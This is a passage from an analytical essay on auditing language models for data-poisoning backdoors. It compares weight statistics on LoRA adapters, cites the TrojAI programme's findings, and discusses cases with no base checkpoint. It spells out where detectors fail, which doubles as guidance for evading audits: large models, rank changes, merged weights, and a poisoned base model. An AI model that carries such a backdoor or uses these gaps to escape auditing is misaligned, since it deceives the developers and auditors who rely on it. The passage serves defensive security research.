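where ‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The statistic is the standard deviation of these 196 sizes. It takes less than a second to compute, and it worked perfectly on the smaller of two models but poorly on the larger:

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Range for clean adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.24 to 10.52 (4 adapters) | 5.78 to 6.32 (4 adapters) |
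| Range for poisoned adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.62 to 11.19 (30 adapters) | 5.73 to 6.42 (19 adapters) |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Even the perfect result is fragile. The lowest poisoned value is 1% above the highest clean one, a gap about a third as wide as the range of the four clean values. With a few more clean adapters, the clean and poisoned values could easily have overlapped.

In the larger model, the random seed that set the adapter's starting weights affected the statistic more than the poison did. The comparison between the two sizes is slightly unfair, because some of the larger model's adapters had seen only three or five poisoned examples and their backdoors rarely worked. But the statistic also failed on adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples, which had a 96% attack success rate. Its average for them was identical to its average for clean adapters. None of the 18 other statistics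 that Lelle tried did much better, and the best had an AUROC of 0.70.

The alarm threshold depends on settings unrelated to poisoning, such as a LoRA adapter's rank, which is the width of its two thin matrices. A threshold calibrated at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. On a small Llama model, the original statistic had an AUROC of 0.56, while several others perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. With so few adapters, random scores would put all the poisoned ones above or all below the clean ones one time in ten, so some of the 19 statistics could be expected to succeed by luck.

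Sun and colleagues got near-perfect results on models at least as large as the one on which Lelle's statistics failed, so size alone can't explain the failure. Their detector examines whole matrices and learns to recognize poisoning from labelled examples, whereas Lelle reduced each adapter to one number. They also poisoned 5% of much larger datasets, which probably left stronger traces than a handful of poisoned examples would. An auditor facing an unknown attack on an unfamiliar model would have neither the labelled examples nor the stronger traces.

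Lelle also found that the trigger a model learns can differ from the one the attacker intended. The Qwen model responded to nearly any mention of an RFC (an internet standards document), while two of the three poisoned Llama models responded to almost anything that began with "per", including the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity". In such cases, a method that names a single token could give the auditor a working trigger straight away. Naming "ledger" probably would not, because the decoys taught Khilar's models to ignore that word after "Basalt".

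### The verdict of the TrojAI programme

The most extensive tests of weight analysis come from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency began in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and government evaluators ran them on sets of models hidden from the teams. The detectors had to judge models after training, usually without the training data, as an auditor of a released model would.

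Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when reference sets are available. It performs considerably worse on large, complex models, because the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew, although it takes far more computation.

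This fits Lelle's results and gives a reason to doubt that Khilar's will carry over to models hundreds of times larger. They still might, because a method that compares each token with its own normal range may pick up a signal that is lost in an overall measure of the weights, and nobody has tried Khilar's method at scale. Reese and colleagues argue that traditional detection is obsolete for large language models because there are so many possible inputs and newer triggers, such as abstract concepts, are so subtle. Microsoft's scanner has since found simple triggers in such models, but this doesn't show that subtle ones can be found.

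### When there is no base checkpoint

Khilar's method and the adapter detectors all work on the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. If a developer publishes only the finished model, an auditor can't isolate those changes. In Khilar's models, a clean fine-tune altered the weights by about a thousandth of their overall size. Without the base model, an auditor would have to find the trace of one phrase within a change that small.

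The same problem arises when a developer merges an adapter into the base weights before release. An auditor who has the exact base weights can still recover the difference by subtracting them from the merged ones, so Lelle's claim that it is no longer recoverable holds only when the base is missing.

Khilar's method also depends on the base model for the vectors for each token and as the starting point for the clean fine-tunes. The fine-tunes are easier to replace than the base. In an early test with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", subtracting a clean fine-tune ranked "protocol" first, second and first in three models, while subtracting the bare base ranked it first, third and fifth. The clean fine-tunes can be for a different task from the suspect's, but they need to come from the same base.

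An auditor can't get around this by fine-tuning the suspect itself on clean data and using the copies as references. Each copy would start with the backdoor in its weights, so subtracting it from the suspect would cancel out most of what the auditor was looking for. A model from another family wouldn't work either. Haselhorst and colleagues could translate activations between Qwen and Llama, with some loss, but the two families' weight matrices don't correspond entry by entry, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

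A base model published by the suspect developer may carry the backdoor too. If the developer poisoned the base and then fine-tuned it on clean data, the difference between the two models' weights would reflect only the clean data. Weight comparison is therefore most useful when the developer has built on somebody else's model, such as a public checkpoint. If the developer trained the model from scratch, the auditor has to use methods that need only the suspect model, such as Microsoft's scanner.
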